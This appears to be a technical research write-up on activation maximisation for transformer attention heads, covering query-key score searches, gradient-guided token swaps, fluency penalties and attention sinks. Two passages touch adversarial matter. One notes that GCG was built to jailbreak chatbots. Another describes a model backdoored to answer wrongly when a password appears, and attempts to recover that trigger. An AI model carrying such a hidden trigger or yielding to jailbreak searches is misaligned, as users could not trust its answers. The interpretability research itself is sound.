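Ghiasi and colleagues got only noise when they optimised images to activate keys, queries and values. Their target was a single component of the key, query or value vector, summed over all the patches of the image, so it specified neither which patch should attend nor which should receive attention. They started from random noise, penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and averaged over shifted, recoloured and noisy copies of the image, so the failure was probably not due to a crude optimiser.

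Ghiasi and colleagues' explanation was that too many concepts share too few components. The change-of-basis argument offers a different one. Even if a head had exactly one direction for each concept, those directions would not have to line up with individual components. The argument applies to values as well as to queries and keys, because a change of basis between the value and output matrices cancels in the same way. It does not apply to the feed-forward features, which Ghiasi and colleagues read after a nonlinear function that acts on each component separately, because mixing those components would change what the model computes.

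Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since the feed-forward features had both more dimensions and fixed axes. Searching for two patches with a high score would help, because the score does not depend on the basis. If that search also produced noise, the choice of basis could not be the whole cause.

Some evidence suggests that queries and keys in image transformers are easier to interpret together. Yeh and colleagues cite the failed visualisations as part of the earlier work that led them to plot queries and keys in one space. In ViT-32, they found one head that matched coloured patches by hue and another that matched grey patches by brightness. They found these heads by inspecting plots of artificial images made for the purpose, without optimising any image, so the result shows that some heads match patches in interpretable ways but not that a search would find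 those matches.

### The two positions are not interchangeable

The two-by-two table treats the query and key tokens as independent choices. This is accurate only in the first layer, where each position's vector depends just on its token and its place in the text.

In later layers of a left-to-right model, each vector also depends on earlier tokens, so replacing a key token that comes before the query token can change x_j, x_i and the keys at all positions in between. Replacing the query token cannot change x_j, because a token cannot affect the vectors at earlier positions.

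Swapping the token at the query position leaves the key unchanged, so the whole change in the score comes from the new query vector. Swapping the token at the key position can change both vectors, so a higher score may come from a key that matches the query better, from a change in the query itself, or from both. A key swap may even free the search from a trap like the one in the table by shifting the query in the right direction, but it may just as well destroy a match that the search had already found.

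Tokens at positions other than the query and key can matter as much. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Some heads first move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name that followed "Aunt". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", partly because "Sally" carries features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed those features in the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". A search that could edit only "Sally" and the final "Aunt" could not change the first "Aunt", which helps to form the key.

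Liu and Deng (2026) had to allow for the asymmetry when they tested individual features in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They used the weights to predict which features would steer the queries of a head in the next layer and which would attract attention as keys, then removed each feature from a text where it was active. They could cut the text off where the feature was active if it was a query feature, but had to keep the rest of the text for a key feature, because only later queries can attend to that key.

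In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a predicted query feature typically changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature at the same position, depending on the layer. Removing a predicted key feature changed attention from later positions 9 to 37 times as much. The query and key ratios are not comparable, because Liu and Deng measured the two effects differently and averaged the key effect over many later positions. Both sets of ratios show that features chosen from the weights alone influence attention in running text.

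### One score adds up many matches

A residual-stream vector usually carries many features at once. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a fixed vector plus a sum of feature directions e_f, each multiplied by the activation of that feature. Substituting this into the score gives a sum over pairs of features:

s_ij ≈ Σ_f Σ_h z_f z′_h S_fh + bias terms, with S_fh = e_fᵀ W_QK e_h / √d_k

Here z_f is the activation of feature f at the query position, z′_h is the activation of feature h at the key position, and S_fh is how strongly the head matches the two. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 such terms. The autoencoder's reconstruction error adds further terms.

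Liu and Deng derive this formula ignoring normalisation, which makes it an approximation because the model normalises the whole vector, not each feature. They checked 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B and found that normalising each feature individually hardly changed the features' ranking, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 depending on the layer and the side. But the check compared totals for each feature, without the normalisation the model applies in a real text. Kamath and colleagues instead replace the normalisation with a linear approximation at the text under study.

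Kamath and colleagues give an example in which two feature matches contribute to the same attention score. In a text that introduces "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", the model has to predict "Sue". The heads involved matched a "Mary" feature in the query with a feature in the key for the token after "Mary". They also matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle in both the query and the key. The mixed combinations contributed little, as in the two-by-two table, where only the diagonal is large. Unlike in the table, a token here can carry both features, so both matches raise the same score.

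Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, tested such sums by intervening on them. To isolate one kind of match, they averaged the products of query and key components separately over examples where the relevant property matched and examples where it did not. The difference between the two averages shows which directions in the query and key spaces carry the property, and how many there are.

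Researchers trained a single head on an artificial task in which the right position matched the query on two hidden variables. They then swapped the parts of the keys that encoded these variables between the right position and a wrong one. Swapping both parts moved all the attention to the wrong position, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less of it.

Lee and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lists of nine objects in labelled boxes and asked questions such as which box held the jam. Heads could find the box by the object's name or by its place in the list. Place took up two or three dimensions in most heads, and name took up nine or ten. Exchanging either the name part or the place part of the keys moved some of the attention, exchanging both moved most of it, and exchanging random parts had almost no effect. This is good evidence that separate matches add up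 in a language model, though the researchers selected the heads for this task and part of the scores remained unexplained.

In activation maximisation, the highest score may come from a combination of matches that ordinary text rarely contains. Whether combining matches raises the score depends on how much of the vectors' limited length each match uses. Suppose a head has two matches of strength 5 and 9 along perpendicular directions, and the query and key vectors both have length 1. If both vectors point entirely along the stronger match, the score is 9. If they point equally along both matches, it is only 7. But the vectors of real tokens probably can't point entirely along one match. If both vectors have a component of 0.3 along the first match, the score is 0.45, and adding the same component along the second raises it to 1.26. The two matches together use only 18% of the squared length,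 so the search can add more matches by replacing content that doesn't affect the score.

Thompson and colleagues found one such stack, "i.e. for example", for a neuron. Nobody seems to have demonstrated stacking for query-key scores, so for heads it remains an inference from the formula and from examples such as "Aunt Mary Sue".

The terms in the sum may not correspond to sensible matches either. When Lee and colleagues gave their artificial head fewer dimensions than its two variables needed, parts of one variable began to interact with parts of the other. They suggest that the head can still work because the softmax gives the most weight to the highest score. A search for the largest possible score could exploit these accidental interactions, even if they make little difference in ordinary text.

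Maximising the contribution of a single singular pair, σ_r (u_r · x_i)(v_r · x_j) / √d_k, limits the stacking because the other pairs then add nothing to the target. But a single pair may capture only part of a match, such as one of the nine or ten dimensions that Lee and colleagues found for object names. The target is still a product, so the search has to change both positions. It should also fix the sign of one factor in advance, because two negative factors give the same score as two positive ones.

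## Searching over query and key tokens together

Before choosing how to change the query and key tokens, a researcher has to decide how to set their positions. The researcher can either fix the query position i and the key position j for the whole search, or score every permitted pair of positions in the text and take the highest value.

### Fixed positions or the best pair anywhere

When the query and key positions are fixed, all candidate texts are compared at the same distance between the two tokens. In models with rotary position embeddings, attention scores depend on this distance, so the result describes only what the head matches at the chosen distance. A head that normally attends to the previous token may seem to match nothing in particular when the key is eight tokens back.

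Tulchinskii and colleagues left out the rotary embedding to reduce the influence of position. This removes distance from the score and gives the score that the two vectors would have at distance 0. The head never computes that score for two different tokens, because they are never at distance 0. A search can still use it to propose pairs, but those pairs must also score highly at a real distance.

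Scoring each text by its best query-key pair allows the search to find the distance between tokens at which the head responds most strongly. But a 12-token text has 78 such pairs, and some are shortcuts to a high score. The first token may be an attention sink that scores highly with nearly every query, and a position may score highly with itself. Excluding both kinds of pair leaves 55. Gradients also become less informative, because they come only from the pair that currently scores highest and don't show which token swaps would raise another pair above it.

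Averaging over all pairs would avoid that problem, but it rewards texts in which many pairs score moderately well, such as one token repeated 12 times. Thompson and colleagues saw similar repetition when they maximised a model's score for a particular next token. The search often repeated that token until they barred it from the text.

A reasonable compromise is to find the distances at which the head usually attends on ordinary text, then run a separate search at each distance with the query and key positions fixed. Putting the query token last takes the least compute, since later tokens cannot affect the score.

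### Scoring every pair of tokens in the first layer

The surrounding text does not affect the query and key vectors in the first layer, so a program can compute both for every token in the vocabulary at two given positions and then take the dot product of every query with every key.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion query-key pairs. Each head has 64 components, so the dot product for one pair takes 64 multiplications and about as many additions. Scoring every pair takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. A graphics processor that performs 10¹³ operations per second needs about 0.03 seconds for the arithmetic. The full table of scores would fill 10 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, but the program can compute it in blocks and keep only the best pairs.

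The margin takes hardly more compute than the raw score. If the other tokens stay fixed, the term it subtracts depends on the query token but not on the key token. The program can compute this term once for each query token and subtract it from the whole row of the table. This doesn't change the best key for a given query, but it may change which pair in the table is best, because some queries score highly with every key.

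Computer scientists call this task maximum all-pairs dot-product search, and it can be solved approximately in less time. Ballard, Kolda and colleagues (2015), in *Diamond Sampling for Approximate Maximum All-pairs Dot-product (MAD) Search*, draw pairs at random with probability proportional to the square of their dot product, then compute the exact product only for the pairs drawn most often. On data about 350,000 songs, this found the 100 most similar pairs in 7 seconds, compared with about 80 seconds for the full computation. The shortcut is unnecessary for GPT-2 but might help with a vocabulary five times as large, which has 25 times as many pairs. The gain could be smaller than on the song data, because query and key vectors, unlike that data, are short and have few zeros. Squaring also makes large negative scores as likely to turn up as large positive ones, and a search for attention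 has to discard the negative ones.

### Why the full table fails in deeper layers

Suppose a researcher fixes ten tokens of a 12-token text and wants the exact score in a deeper layer for every choice of the other two, the query and key tokens. In that layer, the query vector also depends on the key token, so it must be computed separately for each of the 2.5 billion pairs. At 10,000 texts per second, this would take about 70 hours, and the scores would hold only for those ten surrounding tokens.

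Stand-in vectors can sometimes make a full table of query-key scores possible. *Copy Suppression* includes one for its head near the end of GPT-2 small. For the query, it takes the vector the model's final step uses to predict a token, and for the key, the first feed-forward layer's output for a single token. In 95.72% of the rows, the predicted token had the highest score, which suggests that the head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict. The pattern was much weaker when both sides used the key-type vector, so the head does not simply match similar vectors.

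The researchers caution that this idealised setup does not fully reproduce how the head works in real text. They also already had an idea of what the query would carry when they chose their stand-ins. For a head that nobody has studied, the wrong stand-ins could fill the table with high scores that no text produces. The table is better used to find starting pairs for a search that runs the actual model.

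### Shortlisting swaps with gradients

Most token searches choose their swaps the way greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) does, a method researchers developed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. GCG first writes each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's table of token vectors gives the same result as looking the token up, but the multiplication has a derivative, which a lookup lacks.

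One backward pass through the network then yields a prediction for every possible swap. If g is the gradient of the target with respect to the token vector at one position, and E_u and E_v are the vectors of tokens u and v, the predicted gain from replacing u by v is

g · (E_v − E_u)

For a 12-token text in GPT-2, that makes 603,084 predictions. GCG keeps the tokens with the highest predicted gain at each position, often the top 512. It draws a few dozen or a few hundred swaps from this shortlist at random, runs the model on each resulting text, keeps the best one, and repeats the process from there.

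The prediction assumes that the target changes at a constant rate from one token vector to another. In a deep network, this may not hold over such a large step, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on them to choose one.

### Changing one side at a time

In a deeper layer, the search that takes the least compute fixes either the query token or the key token and varies only the other. This takes 512 runs of the model with a shortlist and 50,257 without one, which is still feasible for short texts.

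Trying a new key token takes more computation than trying a new query token. When the query token comes last, the search can reuse the model's stored intermediate results for all earlier positions and compute only the last one. Changing the key token means recomputing every position from j to i. In both cases the computation can stop at the head's layer.

Fixing one side makes sense when the researcher already has a query of interest, perhaps from a sentence in which the head behaves oddly. To look for the head's strongest match overall, the search can alternate between finding the best key for the current query and finding the best query for that key. The target never decreases, and the search stops when changing either token alone can't increase it. As the two-by-two example showed, the final pair may score well below the best one.

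The simplest remedy is to restart the search from other texts. If one start in ten leads to the best pair, there is about a 4% chance that 30 independent starts all miss it. But nobody knows what fraction of starts lead to the best pair for a real head, and it could be far lower than one in ten.

*ContextBench* gives an example of how badly a search can fail when it changes one token at a time. It trained a version of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. GCG found a one-token password in 2.5% of cases, and a related method in 5.1%. Neither found a password of two or three tokens, which *ContextBench* attributes to the lack of any reward until the password is complete. A query-key score is easier to search because changing one token usually changes the score at least a little, although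 that change can still lead the search in the wrong direction.

### Changing both tokens at once

A joint search also tests changing the query and key tokens at the same time. With 512 candidates for each position, there are 1,024 single swaps but 512 × 512 = 262,144 double swaps, too many to run in every round.

A beam search can reduce the number of runs by keeping several options instead of only the best. It could keep the 64 best key tokens, even if all of them lower the score, and try 512 query tokens with each. That takes 32,768 runs, an eighth of the total. The beam may still discard the right key token, because a token that helps only in combination can score worse than hundreds of others on its own.

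It is cheaper to estimate the double swaps from the single ones. Running the text with a new key token a gives a new key vector k(a) and a changed query vector q(a). Running it with a new query token b gives q(b). If the two effects on the query simply add up, the score with both tokens in place is

s(a, b) ≈ [q(b) + q(a) − q] · k(a) / √d_k

where q is the query vector of the current text. In the first layer q(a) equals q and the formula is exact. In deeper layers it ignores any interaction between the two tokens before they reach the head. Unlike the results of the single swaps, however, it includes the product of the two changes.

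The estimates for all 262,144 pairs take a single matrix multiplication, so the search needs to run the model only on the most promising ones. To estimate the margin, it also subtracts rest(b), the margin's term for the competing scores when b is the query token. In pseudocode, one version is:

```
choose a starting text, a key position j and a query position i
repeat until the budget is spent:
    A = 512 candidate tokens for position j
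    B = 512 candidate tokens for position i
    for each a in A: run the text with a at j; store margin, k(a), q(a)
    for each b in B: run the text with b at i; store margin, q(b), rest(b)
    for each pair (a, b):
        estimate = [q(b) + q(a) - q] · k(a) / sqrt(d_k) - rest(b)
    run the 256 pairs with the highest estimates; store their margins
    run 256 single swaps at the other positions; store their margins
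    if any new text has a higher margin, continue from the best one
```

In a model with rotary embeddings, the stored queries and keys must be the rotated ones. Each round takes 1,536 runs, less than 1% of the number needed to test every double swap. One can turn the procedure into a beam search by keeping the best five texts with different query-key pairs and repeating the steps for each.

Candidate lists built purely from gradients may leave out both tokens of a pair that scores well only in combination. It is safer to take half of each list from the gradient and fill the rest with random tokens and tokens that the model predicts at that position.

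When the search stalls, it can also run every token in the vocabulary once at each of the two positions. This takes 100,514 runs and yields estimates for all 2.5 billion pairs, with about as many multiplications as the table for the first layer. The method follows from the formula for the score, and nobody appears to have tested it on a language model. Its weak point is the assumption that the effects on the query are additive, which could fail for heads that depend on earlier heads having already compared the two tokens.

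### Keeping the text readable

A search that only maximises a target usually ends in strings of unrelated word fragments, punctuation and foreign scripts. Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to avoid this. It adds a fluency term to the target f:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_m H_m, with H_m = −log p(t_m | earlier tokens)

Here t is a text of n tokens, and p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The average of the H_m is the text's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. λ sets how much weight fluency gets. In a large collection of ordinary text, 12-token excerpts had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as fairly normal text.

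The right λ varies with the target and is hard to guess. EPO therefore keeps eight texts at once, each selected for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it creates 32 variants of each text by changing one token, using gradients as GCG does. For each λ it then picks the best of all the variants, and the same variant can be picked for several values of λ. With a single text and λ = 0, the method reduces to GCG. Because the search often gets stuck, EPO discards all but one text every 30 rounds and rebuilds the set. A run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 variants, enough for 50 rounds of the joint procedure with one text.

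The set of eight shows how readability falls as the target value rises. In a search for text that makes "dog" the most likely next token, the most fluent result left "dog" 1.58 below the leading alternative on the model's scale. A stranger text, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", put "dog" 3.24 ahead, which was most of the gain the search found. The highest value, 4.62, came with near-gibberish whose perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) was about 90 times higher.

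A single run is unreliable even with restarts. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron, starting from different random texts, and the highest activation found in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

*ContextBench* tests two versions of EPO that make larger changes while keeping the text fluent. Its targets are the features of sparse autoencoders, which it calls latents. One version prompts GPT-4o every 50 rounds for variations on the current texts. The other freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and uses a second language model to rewrite the rest. Among texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, these versions found higher activations than plain EPO for 57% and 60% of the latents, respectively.

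The rewriting version would be easy to adapt to a head, because the tokens to freeze are clearly the query and key. In the first layer, changing the other tokens can't alter the raw score of a fixed pair, so one can find the pair first and then write fluent text around it. Changing them can still alter the margin, because they also compete for attention. In deeper layers, the search has to score the pair again after the rewriting.

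### ADAPT and the evidence on token searches

Cardoso and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of these methods. Their own method, ADAPT, is meant to get stuck less often. It starts from 5,000 one-token texts and lengthens them with tokens that the model predicts, inserting some in the middle and appending others. It puts the best results into three groups and continues the search separately in each, so that one early success does not displace the others. ADAPT then changes single tokens for 25 rounds, choosing with equal probability between swaps guided by gradients and swaps for tokens that the model predicts. A fluency penalty grows as the search proceeds, though texts that are already fluent enough can be exempt.

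The tests used 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The selection balanced how often each latent is active, how concentrated its activity is on single tokens, and how varied those tokens are. Cardoso and colleagues judged each optimised text by two measures. The activation ratio is the latent's activation on the optimised text divided by its highest activation on a collection of ordinary text. The activation rank is where the optimised text would place among the latent's top 15 examples from that collection, from 1 (above all of them) to 16 (below all of them).

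ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST on 84.0%. BEAST builds text by appending predicted tokens and uses no gradients. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, while ADAPT's average ratio matched or exceeded that of every other method in all six layers. The gap between ADAPT and GCG is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence comes from ADAPT's own developers, who tested it on one small model.

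The ranking of the older methods depends on how much fluency counts. In this comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents. *ContextBench* found EPO ahead on 92.4%, because it counted only texts within its fluency range and most of GCG's fell outside it. Cardoso and colleagues also gave GCG six independent texts, whereas EPO's texts tend to become variations on one another.

To check the gradient ranking, they ran follow-up tests on new swaps generated from texts that GCG had visited for 50 latents. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest were more common near the top. When they drew swaps from the model's own predictions instead, many of the improvements used tokens that the gradient had ranked among the worst, mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient thus finds some very good swaps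 but misses many others, which helps explain why searches fail and is a reason to take candidates from other sources too in a joint search.

The starting text also mattered. GCG was run on 50 latents, many of them difficult, three times from a text the model had written and three times from random tokens. The model's text gave the better result in 62% of comparisons. But even runs from the same text typically reached quite different activations, with a median gap of 20% of the highest activation on ordinary text. Repeated runs are therefore still needed with a good starting text.

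#### Fluency and interpretability

Penalising unnatural text might help the search avoid dead ends, or it might make the result easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding penalties with λ between 0.3 and 9 to GCG. Stronger penalties gave lower activations, so they found no sign that fluency helps the search.

Three raters, including one of the researchers, scored the interpretability of texts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the known examples). Their agreement was moderate. For plain GCG, texts with higher activations also received higher ratings (correlation 0.645), and texts that activated a latent more strongly than every ordinary example were nearly always interpretable. Adding a penalty of λ = 1 to GCG did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's texts were rated significantly higher than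 those from GCG with or without the penalty.

This is evidence against assuming that more readable text is more informative, but it does not settle the question for heads. A latent is supposed to respond to one thing, so a high activation is unlikely to have an irrelevant explanation. A query-key score, however, can add up many unrelated matches, and a fluency penalty might keep the search closer to combinations that occur in real text.

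#### Two latents at once

ADAPT can also maximise two latents at the same position. Adding the activations a and b would let the search increase only one of them, so Cardoso and colleagues used (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, which favours balanced activations. Activations of 1 and 1 give 1,024, while 1.9 and 0.1 give about 497, and 2 and 0 give 2.

The method worked for some pairs of latents, mostly when one responded to a particular token and the other to a broad topic. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search produced text containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). When both latents responded only to narrow sets of tokens, the search could fail because no single position activated both. The experiment was brief and produced examples but no success rate.

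### Applying the results to heads

All of these tests used latents, not attention heads, so applying their results to query-key pairs is an inference. Because a query-key score depends on two positions, a search that changes one token at a time has an additional way to get stuck. Using several starts and mixed sources of candidates probably still helps, but the win rates may differ.

The two-latent objective suggests a way to begin a joint search. Suppose the weights indicate that a head matches feature f in the query with feature h in the key. If neither feature is active, activating only one leaves the product of their activations at zero. It would increase the balanced objective, however, so the search could build up f at position i and h at position j separately before switching to the margin. Narrow latents were an obstacle when both features had to be active at the same position, but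 this objective doesn't require that.

ADAPT would need two changes to work on a head. The first is to how it edits text. ADAPT measures a latent at the last position, so appending a token moves the point of measurement. For a head, the appended token would either become the query or come after it. Replacing tokens, or inserting them before the key, keeps the distance between query and key the same, although an insertion still changes absolute positions. The second change is to the activation ratio, which does not suit a margin because a margin can be zero or negative. One can instead report how far the text's margin exceeds the highest margin found in ordinary text at the same distance. The activation rank needs no change.

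*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) does not search over tokens but traces the signals behind a head's attention from a single run of the model on a given text. In sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something, the same heads received systematically different signals depending on how the prompt was built. When the task appeared in four languages, the model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. Several distinct signals can thus make a head attend, and a search that keeps only the head's highest-scoring pair may find just one of them. Separate groups like ADAPT's might find the others, especially if each group starts from a different kind of text.

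## Maximising the sharpness of the attention pattern

Maximising a query-key score requires choosing a key position as well as a query position, and someone who knows little about a head may not know which key position to choose. Maximising sharpness requires only a query position, because the search looks for text in which attention from that position is concentrated on few positions, wherever they are.

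### Four measures of sharpness

The usual measure is the entropy of the pattern:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

A search for sharp attention patterns minimises their entropy H, which is 0 when one position receives all the attention and ln n nats when n positions receive equal shares. The exponential e^H is the effective number of positions that share the attention. For example, two equal shares have an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and e^0.69 is about 2.

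Later queries can attend to more positions, so their entropy H can be higher. Dividing H by ln n, where n is the number of positions open to the query, corrects for this and puts every query on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest weight is a simpler measure, equal to the share of attention on the most attended position. The sum of the squared weights is the chance that two positions drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, are the same.

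These measures can rank patterns differently. Suppose one query in a 41-token text splits nearly all its attention evenly between two positions, while another gives 0.8 to one position and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining 40. The first pattern has lower entropy (0.69 against 1.24), and so counts as sharper by that measure, because the many small weights in the second together add a lot of entropy. The second pattern is sharper by largest weight (0.5 against 0.8) and by sum of squares (0.50 against 0.64).

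Exchanging the weights of two positions changes none of the four measures. They show how selective a head is, but not what it selects. In the toy example, this produces an unhelpful winner:

| Text | Entropy (nats) | Entropy / ln 3 | Largest weight | Sum of squares | Most attended token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.38 | key and other, tied |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.995 | 0.99 | start |
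| C | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.93 | key |
| D | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.83 | key |

Text B is the sharpest by every measure, although 99.5% of its query's attention goes to the start token and almost none goes to the key token.

### Sharpness without a match

As in a search on the attention weight, putting the query at the first position gives a trivial solution, with an entropy of 0 whatever the token. (Entropy divided by ln n is undefined there, because ln 1 is 0.) A query at the second position can attend to only two tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

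Some heads are also sharp on almost any text. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) describes a head in GPT-2 small that attends to the previous token. The head scored 0.004 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1 for how much a head's attention varies between texts. A search for the text that makes this head sharpest would mostly rank texts by meaningless differences.

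Sharpness can still pick out informative text. Vig and Belinkov ranked 100,000 Wikipedia sentences by the largest attention weight in each, excluding attention to the first token. For one head, the top sentences contained acronyms, and the head attended from part of the acronym to the word that would supply its next letters. Another head attended from commas to the place name before them, as in "Amman, Jordan". However, these results came from ordinary sentences, and a token search can produce text that doesn't resemble them. The results also depended on excluding attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average and more than 97% in some heads.

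### How much attention goes to sinks

Later measurements give similar figures. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that the first position received 56.3% of the attention on average in layers 4 to 11 of the same model. This average covers only queries in the second half of 40-token texts, because earlier queries have few other positions to attend to. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports an average of 46.7% for a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one layer of that model.

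Large models can have more heads of this kind. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average weight on the first token exceeded 0.8 for 46% of heads in the 8B version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. A search that only minimises entropy therefore probably starts close to its trivial solution for most heads in the two larger models.

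Newer designs reduce the problem. Su and colleagues report that a learned gate, which can scale down a head's output directly, lowered the first token's share of attention in the 15-billion-parameter model from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use such gates. Softmax-1, the variant with an extra 1 in the denominator, lowered the share from 65% to 3.3% in another model. But a design meant to absorb the surplus attention doesn't always succeed. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a learned sink, separate from the text, that took much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

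### Why sinks form

The most common explanation is that a query's softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to attend somewhere, and it does the least harm by attending to a token with a small source vector. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the text they examined. Both patterns have low entropy, so a search that minimises entropy can't distinguish them.

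*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this explanation for an artificial task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must, with high probability, give nearly all its attention to the start token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the theorem only guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one such position. A head that replaces the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

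Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks have a further use in deep models. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing would make the vectors at different positions hard to distinguish. Attention to the first token slows this mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the start token than with it. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks in those trained on contexts of 128 tokens, but many in those trained on longer contexts.

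Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, agree that the lengths of the training texts matter, along with the number of dimensions in each head, but conclude that a model can do without sinks. They argue that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens, and they found that changes to the model's design suppressed the sinks without worsening its language modelling. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's theorem, which concerns one task and attention whose weights must add up to a fixed amount, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that language models need sinks to perform well.

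What produces the sink in the model under study matters more for a token search. In GPT-2 small, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to the first position rather than the token there. The learned query bias adds an amount to each key's score that depends only on the key, and this amount is exceptionally large for the first position. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left the average weight at 0.561, but giving the first position the position vector of the second reduced it to 0.017. Changing the first token is therefore unlikely to remove this sink. They point out that other models without query biases or position vectors also have sinks, so the cause must differ between models.

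### The effect of length on the largest weight

Suppose one position scores Δ higher than each of the other n − 1 positions, which all score the same. Its weight is

a = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

and solving for Δ gives the score gap needed for a given weight:

Δ = ln( (n − 1) a / (1 − a) )

An attention weight of 0.9 requires a score gap of 4.4 with 10 positions, 9.1 with 1,000 and 13.7 with 100,000. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required gap. The score margin stays at 2.2 at any length because it equals the log-odds of the weight.

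In a trained model the gap can't grow without limit, because the scores have a ceiling. If a head could produce a gap of at most 6, its largest possible weight against equal competitors would be 0.98 with 10 positions, 0.29 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 100,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of positions, n, grows. In practice, the attention of a head trained on sets of at most 16 items spread out as the sets became larger.

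The temperature is a number that divides all the scores before the softmax, so lowering it widens every gap between them. In a task on tables of cards, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) found that the best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for the softmax and shows that α-entmax, an alternative that can set weights to exactly 0, avoids it. Adjusting the temperature and switching to α-entmax both require changing the model.

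A search that can choose the length of its text will therefore favour short texts. Dividing the entropy by ln n does not prevent this. With a constant gap of 5, the normalised entropy is 0.15 with 10 positions and 0.93 with 1,000. The division corrects for the maximum entropy, but not for the larger gap that a longer text needs to get equally sharp attention.

### The gradient of the entropy

The gradient of a single weight, a_j(1 − a_j) for its own score and −a_j a_m for a competitor's, leads by the chain rule to the gradient of the entropy:

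∂H/∂s_j = −a_j (ln a_j + 1) + a_j Σ_m a_m (ln a_m + 1)

The weights sum to 1, so the sum on the right equals 1 − H, and the expression simplifies to

∂H/∂s_j = −a_j (ln a_j + H)

Raising a position's score lowers the entropy H only if its attention weight a_j is already greater than e^−H. Minimising entropy therefore increases the lead of positions that are already ahead. If a sink is ahead at the start, the gradient favours swaps that strengthen it.

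The gradient also vanishes at both extremes. In a uniform pattern, every weight is 1/n, so ln a_j is −ln n and H is ln n, and the two cancel. This is a problem because the search has not yet made progress. In a pattern with a single weight of 1, H is 0, ln a_j is 0 at that position, and a_j is 0 at the others. The zero gradient does no harm here, because the search has reached its goal.

The case of one leading position and equal competitors shows how slow the start can be. There the gradient with respect to the leader's score is

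∂H/∂s = −Δ a(1 − a)

which is the gradient of the leader's own weight multiplied by −Δ. For 12 positions and a gap of 0.1, it is −0.008, while the weight has a gradient of 0.083. At a gap of 2 the entropy gradient is −0.48, and by a gap of 10 it has shrunk to −0.005. The sum of squared weights has the gradient 2a_j(a_j − Σ_m a_m²), which also vanishes for a uniform pattern. The gradient of the largest weight does not.

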